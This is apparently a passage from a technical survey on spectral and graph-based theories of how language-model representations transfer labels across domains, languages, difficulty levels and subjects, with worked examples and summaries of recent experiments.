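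With k = 3, the features that minimise the spectral contrastive loss leave out the mixed pattern, so a probe trained only on the two film prefixes also classifies both car prefixes correctly. The labels spread from films to cars through "superb" and "dreadful". "Unpredictable" hinders this because it is praise for a film but criticism of a car. Swapping the probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 would make both car predictions wrong, as swapping p_D and p_DC did for the photos.

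### Contexture theory

The most general account of this kind is the contexture theory in *Contextures*. It pairs each input with a context variable, which can be almost anything that occurs with the input, such as a label, a caption, a view or a neighbour in a graph. In a thesis with the same main title, Zhai lists the inputs and context variables for familiar models. For BERT, the input is a text and the context variable is the masked text. For GPT, the context variable is the first few tokens of the text.

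The central object is the expectation operator, which takes any function of the context variable and returns, for each input, the function's average given that input. In the example above, the prefix is the input and the next token is the context variable. A function that is 1 for "superb", −1 for "dreadful" and 0 for the other tokens has averages of 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3 given the four prefixes, which is the class pattern. The operator's leading singular functions are the patterns that this averaging shrinks least, and according to the theory, they are the target of a large class of training methods. The theory leaves out the constant pattern because a probe can add a constant itself.

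The augmentation graph arises when the input is an original and the context variable is one of its views. One step of the walk on this graph goes from a view to an original and back to a view, so the graph's eigenvalues are the squares of the operator's singular values. Going from an original to a view and back defines a walk on a graph whose nodes are originals. In the three-view example, this walk stays at original A with probability 3/4 and moves to B with probability 1/4. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 1/2, the same as the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph of views.

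*Contextures* proves that the leading singular functions are the best possible features for tasks that are compatible with the context. Compatibility runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well some function of the context variable can predict the task. Write s_i for the i-th largest singular value after the constant one. For a task with a given compatibility, the best k features have a worst-case error of

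(s_1² − compatibility²) / (s_1² − s_{k+1}²).

The task has variance 1, so an error of 1 is no better than guessing the mean. In the film and car example, s_1² is 0.6, and with two features s_3² is 0.1. A task with a squared compatibility of 0.5 then has a worst-case error of 0.2. But the proof of optimality requires the squared compatibility to be at least the average of s_1² and s_2², which is 0.45 here. The task of telling praise from complaint has a squared compatibility of only 0.3, so the theorem doesn't cover it, even though a probe can solve it perfectly. The result also concerns the best probe for the whole population, so it doesn't explain how labels from films carry over to cars.

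#### Tests on tables and digits

None of the experiments in *Contextures* uses a language model. The most direct one uses measurements of 4,177 abalones, a kind of shellfish. Each animal's context variable is one of its 30 nearest neighbours, chosen at random, and the graph is small enough to calculate its eigenfunctions exactly. A network trained with VICReg learned 128 features whose correlation with the exact eigenfunctions, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached about 0.9. This is much better evidence than benchmark scores that training finds the eigenfunctions. With three hidden layers, the match improved as the network widened to 512 units per layer, then declined, possibly because larger networks are harder to optimise.

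A second set of tests examined whether the singular values alone can predict how useful a context will be. In theory, a moderate association between input and context is best. A context with too weak an association contains too little information. When the association is too strong, the singular values fall slowly, a probe needs many features, and the graph nearly splits into separate pieces. The tests compared a score based on this idea with actual prediction error for 140 contexts on each of 28 datasets. The median correlation was 0.587, but the values ranged from −0.349 to 0.938. The tests used the exact eigenfunctions as features, so they don't show whether a trained network would behave the same way.

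The theory describes only the minimum of each loss, ignores the architecture and assumes that the distribution of inputs never changes. Its theorem about reconstructing an input from a corrupted version also assumes squared error, but language models train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct token. Even with squared error, treating the next token as a label gives common tokens more weight, so the features are the plain singular functions only if all tokens are equally common.

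### Predicting the next token or a hidden one

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) applied the spectral argument directly to text in *Look Ahead or Look Around?*. Their matrix has a row for each conditioning text and a column for each target token, and its entries are divided by square roots as in the normalised adjacency matrix. They replaced cross-entropy with a version of the spectral contrastive loss and proved that minimising it gives the matrix's leading singular vectors. In the film and car example, the singular values are 1, 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues.

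The replacement matters because cross-entropy leads to logarithms of probabilities, which are undefined for the many tokens that never follow a given prefix. InfoNCE has the same problem with pairs that never occur. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied next-token training without this replacement. They found that it implicitly factorises a centred matrix recording which words follow which contexts, and that it learns the most important factors first. This gives a spectral account of ordinary language-model training, but it concerns a different matrix, and the transfer theorems don't cover it. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses another matrix, the probabilities of continuations given their contexts, to define the patterns a language model can learn.

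Even in the spectral version, the transfer argument depends on the relative sizes of the features, but the loss doesn't determine them. A next-token model has features for the prefix and a separate list of weights for each token, so doubling one feature for every prefix and halving the matching token weights leaves every prediction unchanged. In the film and car example with k = 4, the car predictions depend on whether the class or the mixed pattern has the larger feature, as in the four-node graph, but minimizing the loss no longer determines which is larger. A small, equal penalty on the features and the token weights would restore the correct order, because it gives larger features to patterns with larger singular values.

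#### Why masked models might classify better

Zhang and colleagues used their result to explain why masked models had done better at classification. BERT-large scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, while GPT-2 medium, a next-token model of similar size, scored 72.8. Their bound on a linear probe's error adds two terms:

- a constant times the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values
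- a constant times the chance that a text and its target token have different labels

They treat the second term as negligible, but a single token often has no clear label. In the film and car example, "acting" follows praise as often as complaint. Even the best assignment of labels to tokens is wrong for 35% of pairs, although a probe on three features makes no errors.

For the first term, they calculated the singular values for an artificial language in which each token depends only on its position and the text's class. When 4 of a text's 16 tokens are hidden, the masked model's matrix has one singular value of 1 for each class, and the rest are at most 0.45. Hiding 8 tokens lowers that maximum to 0.26. The next-token matrix has a singular value of 1 for every combination of class and position, so it splits into many more pieces.

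This split arises because the language has a separate vocabulary for each position, which is unrealistic. A three-token prefix and a four-token prefix can then never have the same next token, though in real text they often do. Zhang and colleagues also compared trained networks on the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the masked model gave different texts more similar features. That measurement depends on the networks as well as on the links in the text.

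Changing the training objective gives better evidence. A 16-layer model was trained to predict either of the next two tokens instead of always the next one, which should create more links in the graph. After fine-tuning, its average GLUE score was 76.0, up from 74.1 with ordinary next-token training. The largest gain was on judging whether a sentence is grammatical (30.9 to 34.2), while the score on film-review sentiment fell slightly (90.3 to 89.9). The improvement fits the theory, but predicting further ahead may also help for other reasons.

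### What the theorems cover and what they leave out

If a language model's features did minimise the spectral contrastive loss on the graph of prefixes, the transfer theorems of HaoChen and colleagues would apply unchanged. However, common tokens make it hard to meet the relative expansion requirement that η be at least 8δ². Suppose that 5% of the time the next token is a word like "the" that can follow anything, so the walk jumps to a random prefix. If each cluster holds 1% of all text, δ is at least 0.0495 and 8δ² is about 0.02, so at least 2% of every target prefix's links would have to go to its own class in the source. The random jumps alone leave the eigenvectors unchanged and multiply every eigenvalue except that of the constant pattern by 0.95. Labels could therefore still transfer even if the requirement isn't met, but this theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

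There is no corresponding proof for fine-tuning all of a model's weights. The formula for a probe's scores on the target assumes fixed features, but fine-tuning changes them as the model learns the labels. Fine-tuning can strengthen a useful pattern or one that works only on the source.

Generated answers raise a different problem, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. Treating each answer as a class would make the theorems useless, since their error bounds grow in proportion to r and they need more features than there are clusters. Treating each token as a separate classification keeps r at 50,000, but then one wrong token changes the prefix for every later token, and the theorems can't account for the errors that follow.

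Many language tasks also lack classes that match across domains. An easy arithmetic problem and a hard one rarely have the same answer, and the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice test is unrelated to the subject of the question. The graph account fits better if the input is a question with a proposed answer and the classes are "right" and "wrong". Labels would then spread only if right answers to hard questions were linked more strongly to right answers to easy questions than to wrong ones.

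### From one language to others

Languages make convenient domains because a sentence about sport belongs to the same class in English and in Kazakh. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) came close to adding links experimentally. They further trained XLM-R, a 270-million-parameter masked language model from 2020, on translated sentences in one of four language pairs. In one version, they used an InfoNCE loss with each sentence and its translation as a positive pair. They then trained on English labels only and tested on nine other languages, both in classifying sentences by topic and in tagging words by part of speech. The table gives XLM-R's original accuracy and the range of changes across the four language pairs.

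| Further training | Topic, linear layer only | Topic, all weights | Part of speech, linear layer only | Part of speech, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Translations as positive pairs | +0.10 to +0.15 | −0.01 to 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.04 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Predicting masked tokens | −0.04 to +0.02 | 0.00 to +0.01 | +0.06 to +0.10 | −0.02 to +0.02 |

With a frozen network, the results look much as the graph account predicts. A translation keeps the topic, so the new pairs link each topic to itself in another language, and topic accuracy rose. Links between whole sentences give little information about which words are verbs, and part-of-speech accuracy hardly changed. Training on the same text by predicting masked tokens instead did not improve topic accuracy.

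The Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh pairs count against this explanation. They contain no English, so they add no direct links to the labelled language, yet they raised topic accuracy by 0.11 and 0.13. The contrastive loss may instead have given XLM-R better features for whole sentences in every language. Testing on English would have helped to separate the two explanations, but it wasn't among the nine test languages. Fine-tuning all the weights also removed the advantage of using translation pairs. Without any pairs, it reached 0.88, slightly above the best frozen network.

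Veitsman and colleagues found that the closeness of translations in the features didn't reliably predict accuracy. The theorems give a reason to expect this, because closeness between translations corresponds to p_D, but transfer depends on how far p_D exceeds p_DC, the links to a different class in the other language.

In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a closer relation in models that received four labelled examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. They tested six models of up to 4 billion parameters on seven tasks, using 18 languages in all. Similarity between two languages' features tracked transfer much better than linguistic similarity did, though the gap varied with the task and model. Feature similarity may partly reflect how well a model handles the target language, regardless of the examples' language.

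The same problem affects their finding that languages with high scores as targets make poor sources (correlation −0.932). They rated each source by its average score on all the other languages. English is the easiest target, so leaving it out lowers the average for English as a source. If the choice of source had no effect, this calculation would give a correlation of exactly −1.

Representations of different languages may also align without any links between the languages. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that had each trained on a single language and found that a rotation roughly aligned their features. When they inserted rotated features from an English model into a German one, the German model's answer to a factual question usually changed to the English model's. In graph terms, two separate graphs with the same shape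 have matching eigenvectors, but a probe for one language can work on the other only after someone finds the rotation.

### From easy problems to hard ones

A supervisor may be able to label easy problems but not hard ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how well training on questions of one difficulty carries over to questions of another. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, using the answers of thousands of language models, and divided each benchmark into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned all the weights of a model on one group and tested it on the other nine, repeating this for seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

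Gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the gap grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the easiest group helped with nearby groups but not with the harder half. On ARC, a set of school science questions, there was almost no gain on any group. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

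Hase and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy data was often nearly as good as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and theirs partly to how people measured difficulty. School grade and similar human ratings barely matched what was hard for models, so "easy" training sets in earlier studies probably included questions that were hard for models. However, Kordi and colleagues used small training sets. A tenth of ARC is 117 questions, which may be too few to teach an already fine-tuned model much about questions of any difficulty.

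The steady decline with distance resembles labels spreading along a chain, where each group is linked mainly to its neighbours. The decline would also occur if fine-tuning taught a style of answer suited to one level of difficulty.

The training method also seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that Qwen models trained on 802 simpler planning tasks improved on harder ones under every method tried except plain supervised fine-tuning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), by contrast, reports that models trained on easier problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, failed on harder ones. The five models tested were each trained on one level of difficulty, and those trained on the hardest levels could also solve easy problems.

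### From one subject to the next

Most recent experiments on transfer between subjects use reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared 18 such models with their versions before this training, and also trained new ones. Gains carried over between mathematics and code but not to less structured subjects such as law, finance and medicine. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found even narrower effects. Training on mathematics steadily improved results on other mathematics tests, helped only marginally with code and science questions, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on mathematics damaged other skills more than reinforcement learning did, but neither brought large gains outside mathematics.

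*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation closer to the graph account. Mathematics, code and science improved when the model trained on other subjects, while logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when it trained on them directly. The paper links this to pretraining, where the first three are far more common. Pretraining on more text from a subject could create more connections to it. It could also give the model knowledge that any later training brings out, without labels spreading between subjects.

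Kordi, Philippy, Veitsman and their colleagues measured difficulty or the similarity of features, but not the connectivity the theorems require, which is how much more often links lead to the right class than to a wrong one. Shen and colleagues' method for estimating link strengths would work for text with little change, using groups such as English sport, German sport and German politics. Comparing those estimates with transfer across many pairs of languages would test the graph account directly on language models.
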